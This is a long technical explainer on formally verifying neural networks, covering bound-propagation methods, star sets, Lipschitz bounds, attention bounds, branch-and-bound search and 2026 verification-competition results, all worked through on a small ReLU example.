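A linear layer turns c into Wc + b and each gᵢ into Wgᵢ, with no error at all. At an unstable ReLU, the tool keeps the slope of the upper line and adds a new factor that covers the error. In the example, 0.5z + 0.5 + 0.5β covers everything from 0.5z to 0.5z + 1, so:

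- x₁ = β₁ and x₂ = β₂
- z₁ = β₁ + β₂ and z₂ = β₁ − β₂
- ReLU(z₁) becomes 0.5β₁ + 0.5β₂ + 0.5 + 0.5β₃
- ReLU(z₂) becomes 0.5β₁ − 0.5β₂ + 0.5 + 0.5β₄
- y becomes β₁ + 1 + 0.5β₃ + 0.5β₄, which lies in [1 − 2, 1 + 2] = [−1, 3]

The upper bound is again 3, but the lower bound is worse than the one from intervals. A zonotope needs a lower line parallel to the upper one, which corresponds to α = 0.5 in CROWN (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*). The method also lets β₃ and β₄ vary freely, although the inputs determine both errors in the real network. Each layer processes the centre and all q generators, so the method takes about as much computation as q + 1 runs of the network, and every unstable neuron adds another generator.

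The factors have a further use. β₁ stands for the same quantity in the input and the output, so a condition on the output says something about the input. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, use this to discard inputs that are already known to be safe. Suppose the property is y ≤ 2.5, which the bound of 3 cannot prove. A violation requires

β₁ + 1 + 0.5β₃ + 0.5β₄ > 2.5, and therefore β₁ > 0.5.

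Only inputs with x₁ above 0.5 can violate the property, so the tool repeats the calculation for x₁ from 0.5 to 1:

- z₁ and z₂ lie in [−0.5, 2], and the upper line is 2(z + 0.5)/2.5 = 0.8z + 0.4.
- y ≤ 0.8(z₁ + z₂) + 0.8 = 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4

This proves the property. Koller and colleagues combine the step with splitting into cases, where it reduced the average number of subproblems from 1,611 to 652 on the ACAS Xu tasks and from 4,402 to 1,529 on the safeNLP chatbot questions. Each round took longer, but the longest verification time fell by 53.5% and 37.7%, respectively. All the hidden layers can share the factors in this way, and the method needs only matrix operations, which graphics processors carry out quickly.

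### Star sets

A star set has a centre and directions like a zonotope, but it also allows linear conditions on the factors. In the definition that Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, give for their verification tool, with the factors written as β:

x = c + β₁v₁ + … + β_m v_m, where Pβ ≤ q.

With these conditions the tool can describe a ReLU's output h more tightly than a zonotope can. For the example, it introduces h₁ and h₂ with

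h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ 0.5z + 1,

which enclose the ReLU's graph in a triangle. The tool then finds the smallest and largest h₁ + h₂ by linear programming, a standard way to optimise a linear formula under linear conditions. The result is [0, 3]. The lower bound is exact because the triangle excludes negative outputs, but the upper bound has the same error as before.

NNV3 can also split the star set wherever a ReLU changes sign. In the example this produces four sets:

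- z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0: y = z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ ≤ 2
- z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0: y = z₁ = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2
- z₁ ≤ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0: y = z₂ = x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2
- z₁ ≤ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0: y = 0

The exact mode of star-set analysis loses no precision, but k unstable neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ sets. The approximate mode keeps a single set but solves linear programs to find the ranges of the neurons. Koller and colleagues judge star sets too computationally demanding for large networks.

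In return, star sets are flexible. Tumlin and colleagues used some directions to represent uncertain weights instead of uncertain inputs. On a network that reads handwritten digits, they allowed every weight in one layer to vary by up to 0.2% of that layer's weight range, which is about the error from rounding weights to 8 bits. They proved that 69 of 100 images kept their classification, while an earlier method could prove this for only 13.

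### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz bound is a number L that satisfies the bounded-rate-of-change property, and tools can find one without following any particular set through the network. The usual methods measure the distance ‖x′ − x‖ as an ordinary straight line, instead of by the largest change in any single input. The quickest way to find an L is to multiply the spectral norms of the layers. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, and a ReLU never increases distances. In the example:

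- The first layer has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) and lengthens every vector by √2.
- The second layer is (1, 1), whose norm is √(1 + 1) = √2.
- L = √2 × √2 = 2

The output at the centre of the box is 0, and the corners are √(1 + 1) ≈ 1.41 away, so y ≤ 0 + 2 × 1.41 ≈ 2.83. The norms take very little computation, and the same L works for every input set.

Here L = 2 is the network's true steepest slope. The error arises because the calculation applies that slope along the box's diagonal, while the output rises that steeply only along x₁, where the box extends a shorter distance of 1 from the centre. If engineers measure distance by the largest change in any input, the true constant is again 2, which would give the exact bound of 2. But the layer norms for that distance are 2 and 2, so their product is 4, which gives a bound no better than the one from intervals.

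In larger networks, the product itself is usually too high. Zhang and colleagues warn that bounds based on matrix norms can be very loose. The direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most, as a variation of the example shows:

y = 0.5 ReLU(2x₁) + 2 ReLU(0.5x₂)

The layer norms are 2 and √(0.25 + 4) ≈ 2.06, and their product is 4.12. But the output's slope with respect to each input is at most 1, so the true Lipschitz constant is √(1 + 1) ≈ 1.41.

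Semidefinite programming can recover this figure by treating the layers together. Between any two inputs, a ReLU's output changes by an amount Δh between zero and the change Δz in its own input, so Δh(Δz − Δh) ≥ 0. The solver looks for the smallest L² and some multipliers tᵢ ≥ 0 such that, for all values of Δx and Δh,

L²‖Δx‖² − (Δy)² − 2 Σ tᵢ Δhᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δhᵢ) ≥ 0.

The sum is never negative in the real network, so this condition implies |Δy| ≤ L‖Δx‖. The condition holds for all values exactly when a symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalues, a constraint that semidefinite programming can handle. In the variation, t₁ = 0.5 and t₂ = 8 satisfy the condition with L² = 2, which gives the exact constant. In the original example, the result remains 2 because no valid L can be lower than the true slope.

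The method still permits combinations of Δh that no pair of inputs would produce. It also covers the whole input space, even if the network is much flatter within X. The matrix has a row for every input and hidden neuron. The running time of general-purpose solvers grows at least with the cube of the number of rows, so in practice the method suits small networks.

### The convex relaxation barrier

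Backward substitution, zonotopes and the approximate star set all gave an upper bound of 3, and no other choice of lines would have lowered it. At the input (1, 0), z₁ and z₂ are both 1, and the triangle for each neuron permits h = 0.5 × 1 + 1 = 1.5. A method that relates each h only to its own z has to allow both neurons to take this value at once, which gives a sum of 3. In the real network, h₁ and h₂ are both 1 at this input.

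Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. Convex here means that the permitted set has no dents, so an optimiser cannot get stuck at a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood. Salman and colleagues showed that many published methods are special cases of one scheme, which gives each activation function its own convex description. The tightest bound this scheme can produce, which for ReLU networks comes from the triangles, is also the tightest available to methods that start from the dual problem, a reformulation common in optimisation.

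To find out how much the barrier matters, they calculated the best possible result for image classifiers of various sizes, using more than 22 years of processor time. This result was only slightly better than that of an existing fast method. The smallest image changes with which an attack fooled the networks were 1.5 to 5 times larger than the largest changes proven harmless. Part of that gap could be due to weak attacks, but a large gap also remained when an exact verifier supplied the true answer. Faster or better-tuned methods of the same kind would therefore gain little.

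One way past the barrier is to add constraints over several neurons. In the example, |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2 because both values come from the same inputs. As ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, it follows that

h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 1 = x₁ + 1 ≤ 2.

This is the true maximum. However, a layer of 1,000 neurons contains 499,500 possible pairs, and describing a group exactly becomes exponentially harder as the group grows, so tools select a few groups that seem promising. α,β-CROWN adds constraints on groups of neurons as cutting planes, which are linear inequalities that remove impossible combinations of values.

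*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier while still treating one neuron at a time. It relates h to the neuron's individual inputs instead of their weighted sum z. In the example, x₁ is at most 1, so:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂
- y = h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2

A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such inequalities, so the tool generates only those that improve the current bound. Semidefinite relaxations of the whole verification problem are also not limited by the barrier, but they are slow. Most competitive verifiers instead split the problem into cases until the simple bounds are good enough.

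### Smooth activation functions

Functions such as tanh have no straight parts, so every neuron needs an upper and a lower bounding line. Where the curve bends downwards, Zhang and colleagues use a tangent as the upper line and the chord between the end points as the lower one. Where it bends upwards, they swap the two. If the range includes both kinds of bend, the upper line starts at the curve's left end point and is tangent to the curve further right.

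Replacing both ReLUs in the example by tanh gives an upper line through (−2, −0.964) that touches the curve near z = 0.77:

- tanh(z) ≤ 0.582z + 0.199
- y ≤ 0.582(z₁ + z₂) + 0.398 = 1.163x₁ + 0.398 ≤ 1.56

The true maximum is 2 tanh(1) ≈ 1.52, and intervals give 2 tanh(2) ≈ 1.93. The line gives a much closer bound than it did for the ReLU because it touches the curve near z = 1, where the maximum occurs. A smooth function is therefore not necessarily harder to bound, although splitting its input range in two doesn't make it exactly linear on either half, as it does for the ReLU.

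### Attention and transformers

Transformers, the networks behind language models and many recent image classifiers, divide their input into tokens, such as words or patches of an image. For each token, an attention layer calculates a score sⱼ for every token j by multiplying two lists of numbers, the query and the key. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function and outputs the weighted average of further numbers, the values:

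aⱼ = exp(sⱼ)/(exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)).

Attention is hard to bound because it multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, and because each softmax weight depends on all the scores.

For a product of q and k, tools use flat planes instead of lines. Since (q − q_min)(k_max − k) can never be negative,

qk ≤ k_max q + q_min k − q_min k_max,

and exchanging the roles of the minimum and maximum gives a second plane. If q and k both lie in [−1, 1], the planes are q − k + 1 and k − q + 1. At q = 1 and k = −1 the first gives 3 and the second gives −1, the exact product, while at q = −1 and k = 1 it is the other way round. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, use a weighted average of the two planes and optimise the weight for each product, as α-CROWN does with its slopes. Huang, Wei and colleagues, in *Parameterized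 Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, also propose adjustable linear bounds for these products.

Liu and colleagues tested sentiment classifiers in which one word of a sentence could change. With one layer, the largest ε they could prove was about the same as with a fixed plane. With six layers, it was up to 3.6 times larger than with a fixed plane, because small improvements in the early layers add up. Most of their networks used a simplified normalisation without division by the standard deviation, so the figures do not cover every step of an ordinary transformer.

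Interval bounds are particularly loose for softmax. If two scores each lie in [−1, 1], either weight can reach 0.88, and adding the two upper bounds gives 1.76, although the weights always add up to 1. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) avoids this by bounding the weighted average directly. It proves that the average is lowest when the tokens with the smallest values have their highest possible scores and the rest have their lowest. After sorting the K tokens by value, a tool has to check only K + 1 cases instead of 2ᴷ.

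For three tokens with values 0, 1 and 3 and scores between −1 and 1, the four cases are:

- all scores low: (0 + 1 + 3)/3 = 1.33
- first score high: (0 + 0.368 + 1.104)/(2.718 + 0.368 + 0.368) = 0.43
- first two high: (0 + 2.718 + 1.104)/(2.718 + 2.718 + 0.368) = 0.66
- all high: 1.33

The exact minimum is 0.43, whereas bounding each weight separately would give a lower bound of 0.063 × (0 + 1 + 3) = 0.25. In a test on images of handwritten zeros and ones, each cut into 16 patches, the method proved robustness at ε = 0.03 for 77.8% of the correctly classified images, compared with 20.3% for CROWN. With all ten digits and ε = 0.02, it proved robustness for only 12.9%, compared with 3.3% for CROWN. No method can compute tighter bounds from the score ranges alone, so further improvement requires tracking how the scores depend on one another.

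Polynomial zonotopes allow products of factors such as β₁β₂, so they can represent a query times a key exactly. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) extends them to softmax by taking the differences between scores before computing bounds, so the bounds still reflect that one weight falls as another rises. The extra precision takes a lot of computation. The synthetic experiments in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) use a two-layer transformer with only 1,218 parameters.

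For language models the size of GPT-2 (2019), proofs still cover only parts of the model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used zonotopes to examine the simplified networks that researchers substitute for single layers to interpret those layers. They proved limits on how far a substitute can deviate from the real layer when words are replaced with synonyms. Because verifiers could not carry a set of inputs through the whole model, Ladner and Althoff constructed a new set at each layer from perturbed examples, so the layer proofs do not combine into a proof for the whole model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies how a network of this size closes quotation marks, but the verified part is a purpose-built addition, not the mechanism the original model learned.

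Standard attention also has no Lipschitz bound over an unbounded input space, because it multiplies inputs by inputs and its slope can grow without limit. Any useful Lipschitz constant therefore has to apply to a limited region. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) proposes such a local bound.

### Width, size and depth

The width of the input set matters mainly because it determines which neurons are unstable. If the box in the first example has its centre at (1, 0) and half-width r, the upper bounds are:

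| Half-width r | True maximum | Backward substitution | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 7.5 | 10 |

Up to r = 0.5, both neurons are stable, so the network is linear over the whole box and backward substitution is exact. Beyond r = 0.5, the error grows faster than the box. Interval bounds are too high even in the stable region because they lose the dependence between z₁ and z₂.

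The number of neurons determines how much computation the bounds require, but by itself it is a poor predictor of how tight they are. A large network with few unstable neurons can be easier to bound tightly than a small one with many. Training with bounds in the loss function helps so much because it reduces the number of unstable neurons.

The errors compound with depth because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. Suppose each layer only rotates its two inputs by 45 degrees. Intervals then become √2 times wider at each layer. Eight such layers return every point to where it started, but the intervals end up 16 times too wide. By contrast, zonotopes and backward substitution represent the rotations exactly. Ladner and Althoff found larger deviations in the later layers of GPT-2. Attacks also produced larger deviations there, so loose bounds were not the only cause.

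Networks that read a sequence step by step are an extreme case, because every step acts like another layer. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) measured how large a change to one token was provably harmless as its effect travelled further along a text. For two common designs, GRU and LSTM, the change that intervals could prove harmless shrank to about a thousandth of its original size or less after 128 tokens. With zonotopes, it was still at least a tenth of its original size after 1,024 tokens on none of the documents for the GRU and 24% for the LSTM, although this had been expected on most documents. Zonotopes also took 19 times as much computation as intervals for the GRU and 35 times as much for the LSTM.

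Intervals did not collapse on two other designs, Mamba and an S4D-type network, whose step-to-step multipliers are never negative. Such multipliers cannot make two errors of opposite sign cancel, so intervals lose less precision by not tracking cancellation. For the S4D-type network, the zonotope gave a worse result than the interval after 512 tokens on 46% of the documents. The zonotope's linear approximations add errors, so more computation does not guarantee a tighter bound.

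### Choosing a method

For a network with a few physical inputs and a few hundred ReLUs, such as ACAS Xu, backward substitution or zonotopes combined with splitting are a good start. Star sets are worth the computation they require if engineers need the shape of the output set as well as its limits, for example to pass it to a model of the aircraft's motion. For local robustness of an image classifier, CROWN with optimised slopes on a graphics processor is usually the first choice.

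Intervals work well when a loose bound does little harm. For example, engineers choosing number formats for the target computer need to know how large each intermediate value can become, but overestimating it by a factor of two adds only one bit. If the requirement limits how fast the output can change over the whole input space, engineers can try the product of norms first, then semidefinite programming if the result is too high and the network is small enough. For transformers, proofs are realistic only for small models and narrow input sets, so larger models or input sets need statistical evidence instead.

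Engineers can also run several methods and keep the tightest bound, because the true value satisfies every valid bound. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi run both CROWN and their own method and use the higher of the two lower bounds for each alternative class. With any of these methods, the tool must control its rounding errors, or the bound may be slightly wrong.

When a bound fails to prove the property, it helps to search for inputs that violate it before trying a tighter method. If the search in the first example finds an input with y = 2 and the bound is 3, the true maximum lies between 2 and 3. A limit of 1.9 then can't be proved because that input already exceeds it, but a limit of 2.5 may still hold and could justify the additional computing time.

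## Searching for a proof or a counterexample

The network y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂), with z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and both inputs in [−1, 1], has a true maximum of 2. A quick upper-bound calculation gives 3, which is too loose to prove the true property y ≤ 2.5. A complete verifier can settle the property by splitting the problem into cases, but this may take a very long time. Most tools therefore search for a counterexample first, then compute a bound over the whole input set, and split into cases only if the property is still undecided.

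### Gradient search

A gradient search, or attack, starts at a random input and calculates whether the output rises or falls with each input value. It moves every value a small step in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation, returns any value that has left its range to the nearest limit, and repeats. With steps of 0.5, a search for y > 2.5 might run like this:

- Start at (0.2, −0.5), where z₁ = −0.3, z₂ = 0.7 and y = 0.7. Here y rises with x₁ and falls with x₂.
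- Move to (0.7, −1), where y = 1.7.
- Move to (1, −1), where y = 2. No further step increases y.

A search that starts at (−0.5, 0) never moves, because both ReLUs give zero there and small changes to the input don't affect the output. Tools therefore restart from many points. One set of competition tasks was screened to remove easy counterexamples, using 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each.

A successful attack quickly disproves a safety property. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, the verifier α,β-CROWN found most counterexamples in about 0.3 seconds. If an attack fails, a counterexample may still exist. The benchmark SoundnessBench contains planted counterexamples that gradient search has trouble finding. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition between verifiers, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples in the benchmark's 60 tasks, while the third-placed tool, PyRAT,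 found 7.

The competition also included a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which runs an attack, calculates bounds that need little computation, and stops without splitting the problem into cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples and proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 and proved 1,982. Splitting into cases therefore matters mainly for proofs. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, so the comparison somewhat understates what such bounds can do.

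### Reluplex and the encoding as a logic problem

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues treated the search for a counterexample as a logic problem. A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) looks for values that meet a list of conditions, which may include arithmetic and the word "or". Apart from its ReLUs, a network consists of linear equations, which such solvers handle easily. Each ReLU with input z and output h adds a choice:

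(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z ≤ 0 and h = 0).

*Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies these choices as the reason why the number of cases grows exponentially. Reluplex postpones them. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear conditions, and treats z and h as separate variables that may disagree for a time, as *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains. A search for a point with y = 2.6 could begin as follows:

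- The solver meets all the linear conditions with x = (0, 0), h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0.6. But z₁ and z₂ are both 0, so h₁ and h₂ should be 0 too.
- It moves x to (1, 1). Now z₁ = 2 agrees with h₁, but z₂ = 0 still disagrees with h₂.
- It moves x to (1, 0.4). Now z₂ = 0.6 agrees with h₂, but z₁ has fallen to 1.4.

After several failed repairs of the same neuron, the solver splits on it and checks z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 separately. If the property were y ≤ 1.5, the repairs could end at (1, 0), where both neurons satisfy their ReLU conditions and y = 2, giving the solver a counterexample without a split. If the linear conditions alone contradict each other, the solver has a proof without splitting. *DeepSafe* (2017) reports that Reluplex can often safely disregard many of the ReLU conditions in this way.

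### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem with linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. Engineers can write a network in this form and give it to a commercial solver such as Gurobi. Each unstable ReLU, whose input z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, needs one extra variable a:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ua, h ≤ z − l(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}.

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z gives h = z. If a = 0, the third inequality becomes h ≤ 0, which together with h ≥ 0 gives h = 0. The conditions therefore describe the ReLU exactly.

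The solver begins by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. This produces the same triangle around each ReLU as the approximate star set, so the bound is again 3. The solver then fixes one a after another, trying both 0 and 1. This works better when l and u are tight. If they were −10 and 10 for both z₁ and z₂, the starting bound would be 11 instead of 3. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN calculates tight ranges with its own bounds and then uses mixed-integer programming.

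This encoding can give the exact maximum, here 2, as well as a yes-or-no answer. Engineers can use the maximum to see how much margin the network has.

### Branch and bound

Most of the leading tools split on neurons in the same way but use fast bounds such as those of CROWN in each case, instead of solving a linear program. For y ≤ 2.5, with ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5z + 1 for every neuron that is still unstable, the calculation is:

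- No split: y ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3, inconclusive.
- z₁ ≤ 0: y ≤ 0 + (0.5z₂ + 1) ≤ 2, proved.
- z₁ ≥ 0: y ≤ z₁ + (0.5z₂ + 1) = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3, inconclusive.
- z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0: y = z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ ≤ 2, proved.
- z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0: y = z₁ = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, proved.

The three proved cases, called leaves, cover the whole box, so the property holds. Listing every combination of signs would have taken four cases, but the tool needed only three because the bound for z₁ ≤ 0 was good enough without splitting on the sign of z₂.

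These bounds still range over the whole box, although z₁ ≤ 0 holds in only half of it. That does no harm here, but it would if the property concerned y + x₂. With z₁ ≤ 0, the bound is

y + x₂ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 + x₂ = 0.5z₁ + 1,

which reaches 2 at (1, 1), a point that the split has excluded. β-CROWN, a part of α,β-CROWN, brings the split constraint into the bound. Since −z₁ cannot be negative in this case, adding any positive multiple of it gives another valid upper bound:

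y + x₂ ≤ 0.5z₁ + 1 − βz₁, for any β ≥ 0.

With β = 0.5 the bound is 1, which is the exact maximum for this case. The tool uses gradient search to find good values for both β and the slopes α of the lower lines.

Cutting planes let a tool reuse the result of one case in the others. Suppose it has proved that no counterexample exists with neurons 3 and 7 active and neuron 9 inactive. In the notation of the mixed-integer program, it can then add

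a₃ + a₇ + (1 − a₉) ≤ 2

everywhere else, because the sum would be 3 only for the excluded combination. The fewer neurons such an inequality contains, the more cases it excludes. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth in 2026, uses a related technique from logic solvers and records each contradiction as a rule for the rest of the search.

Tools can also shrink the input region within a case by removing parts that the bounds have already shown to be safe. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes such an addition to α,β-CROWN. This addition more than halved both the problem size and the running time in proofs about Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to show that a controlled system settles at its target.

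The order of the splits also matters. The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where its error is −ul/(u − l). This error is 1 for both neurons in the example. A neuron with a range from −0.1 to 2 would have an error of at most 0.095, so splitting on it would gain little unless the later layers magnified the error.

Instead of neurons, a tool can split the inputs. Recalculating the lines for each range of x₁ gives:

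- x₁ from −1 to 0: y ≤ 1.33, proved.
- x₁ from 0 to 1: y ≤ 2.67, inconclusive.
- x₁ from 0 to 0.5: y ≤ 1.8, proved.
- x₁ from 0.5 to 1: y ≤ 2.4, proved.

Splitting input ranges works well for networks with few inputs. Halving each range once produces 32 boxes for ACAS Xu's five inputs, but a 925-digit number of boxes for a small colour image with 3,072 values. PyRAT splits the inputs of small networks and the ReLUs of larger ones. Its developers call it complete only for ReLU networks. A smooth function such as tanh stays curved however many times PyRAT splits its input range, so the tool may never prove a property that holds with no margin.

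### How many cases, and what NP-completeness means

Each split replaces one open case with two, so the number of cases can double with each unstable neuron and reach about a million for 20 neurons. If all 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network were unstable, there could be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. The actual numbers are far smaller because the bounds settle most cases after a few splits.

The count depends on how the network is written as well as on the function it computes. A stable neuron with values from 1 to 3 needs no split, but the same value can be written with two unstable ones:

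z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z).

The Relusplitter benchmark uses this kind of rewriting to make proofs harder without changing any output. In 2026, α,β-CROWN still solved all 120 tasks, while PyRAT solved 94 and SuperSimple solved 52.

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network, but a method that always found one quickly would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can test this clause:

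ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r)) is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false.

Another expression, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between, so it detects inputs that are neither true nor false. A network that adds up these terms has a counterexample exactly when all the clauses can be satisfied at once.

Each complete verifier will therefore fail on some networks of moderate size, unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution, which few computer scientists believe. The theorem does not establish the size at which this begins, or whether the networks engineers build are among the hard ones. The competition includes 100 networks made from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, or about 10³⁰ combinations of values. Four tools solved all of them, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds per task. This is weak evidence about the worst case,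 since random 3-SAT problems of this size are often easy.

An assessor can check a counterexample in a moment because it is a single input. A proof can take much longer to check because it consists of all the leaves, and there may be millions.

### ACAS Xu in 2017 and 2026

In 2017, Katz and colleagues needed between seconds and days to check their ACAS Xu properties, and some runs did not finish, but Reluplex could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 tasks, with a limit of 116 seconds per task. Most of α,β-CROWN's answers took less than three seconds. Property 2 on one network, which has long been among the hardest tasks, took the three tools between 12.9 and 18.1 seconds. Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement, but nnenum, a star-set tool, solved 183 of the tasks without a graphics processor.

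The results are 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Of the counterexamples, 39 are for property 2, which concerns a distant, slow intruder. Property 3 failed on three networks. Judging by the order of the results, these are the three that Katz and colleagues had exempted from it.

### The 2026 competition

The competition's main part, the regular track, had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 tasks. A tool received 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and none for a timeout or an "unknown", and it lost 150 points for each wrong answer. The organisers then divided each tool's points on a benchmark by the best tool's points and multiplied by 100, so every benchmark counted equally and the highest possible total was 2,400.

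| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% |

Some counts in Ladner and colleagues' tables are inconsistent. One table lists 25 benchmarks for Vibecheck in a track that had 24, but the results for the individual benchmarks add up to the totals above. The shares depend heavily on one benchmark, safeNLP, whose small classifiers of chatbot questions account for 1,080 of the tasks. Without it, α,β-CROWN's share falls only to 90.9%, but SuperSimple's falls to 31.7%.

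Vibecheck first entered the competition in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University directed Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, which wrote the program in two months. It combines most of the known techniques, including zonotopes, star sets, optimised slopes, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a graphics processor. It gave no wrong answers, whereas eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or submitted an invalid counterexample. The result shows that people who know the field no longer need years of programming to build a leading tool. A newcomer might not have managed this, since Bak had years of experience with verifiers and is one of the competition's organisers.

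### What size of network is within reach

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, as α,β-CROWN's results on six of the benchmarks illustrate:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that may vary | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
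| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 1–150,528 | 18 of 18 |

α,β-CROWN solved all of the VGG16 tasks, even though VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger transformer. It proved 15 of the 18 properties in less than 27 seconds each, and the other three in 1,050 to 1,103 seconds. Some of these tasks let only one pixel vary, which leaves almost all neurons stable, so the tool needs few splits or none. The successful proofs therefore don't mean that engineers can verify arbitrary networks with 138 million parameters, or even VGG16 for much larger disturbances.

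The drone controller, by contrast, has only 275 parameters, but the properties to be checked cover large regions of its six-dimensional state space. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 68 true properties. No other tool proved any within the time limit of about half a minute per task.

α,β-CROWN left 209 tasks unsolved, and 205 of them come from seven benchmarks of image classifiers and detectors. Twenty-two of those concern classifiers that their developers had trained specifically to make proofs easier. By contrast, it solved every task on the networks that estimate the remaining life of a bearing, and so did six other tools. The stability properties among these tasks let only a few inputs vary, which helps to explain the result.

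Engineers can expect to prove or disprove most properties of a ReLU network with up to about ten physical inputs and a few thousand neurons, even over wide input ranges. For image networks with a few million parameters, they can expect proofs for many images, but not all, when every pixel varies by one or two brightness steps. These methods cannot verify large transformers over realistic input sets.

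### What the scores leave out

A score of 100 on a benchmark means only that no other tool did better. For example, α,β-CROWN scored 100 on a set of traffic-sign classifiers, where it found 36 counterexamples in 45 tasks and no tool proved any property.

A tool's score can also change because of one competitor. On the image transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks, in 1 to 1.5 seconds each, while α,β-CROWN reported 123 and so received 61.5 points instead of 100. Nobody has refuted ACT's answers, but the benchmark's creators had removed every task for which they could find a counterexample, so a false claim of proof would probably have gone unnoticed. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. An engineer with a similar transformer should not rely on ACT's result unless a second tool confirms it.

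Participants propose the benchmarks and vote on which enter the regular track. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24. Vibecheck scored slightly higher than α,β-CROWN on these seven, with 646.1 points against 643.9, so the choice of benchmarks does not explain α,β-CROWN's overall lead over Vibecheck. PyRAT, however, averaged 54 points per benchmark on the seven and 84 on the other 17, so its gap to the leaders depends considerably on which benchmarks are included.

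Some creators also adjust the difficulty. For two sets of image classifiers, they removed the tasks that the original CROWN could already prove, which is why SuperSimple proved nothing there. A user with an ordinary selection of images would see a higher success rate. Tasks with an unusual number of counterexamples have the opposite effect, making the success rate higher than a user would see. All 50 new monotonicity tasks in the competition's second track turned out to have counterexamples, so they don't show how hard monotonicity is to prove.

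Finally, teams may tune their tools for each benchmark, and they have had years to practise on the many benchmarks that date from 2022 to 2024. NNV's team, for instance, selects a different sequence of methods for each benchmark. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no such tuning, so its results may be closer to what a new user will get. The organisers want to reduce tuning in future competitions. Until then, engineers should test several tools on a sample of their own properties before choosing one.

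### When the tool gives no answer

"Unknown" means the tool has tried everything it was set up to do, while a timeout means some cases were still open when the time ran out. Either way, the property may be true or false. Even a timeout after many hours is not evidence of safety, because the remaining cases are the ones with the loosest bounds or the best-hidden counterexamples. If the tool stopped because it ran out of memory or does not support one of the network's operations, the result gives even less information about the property.

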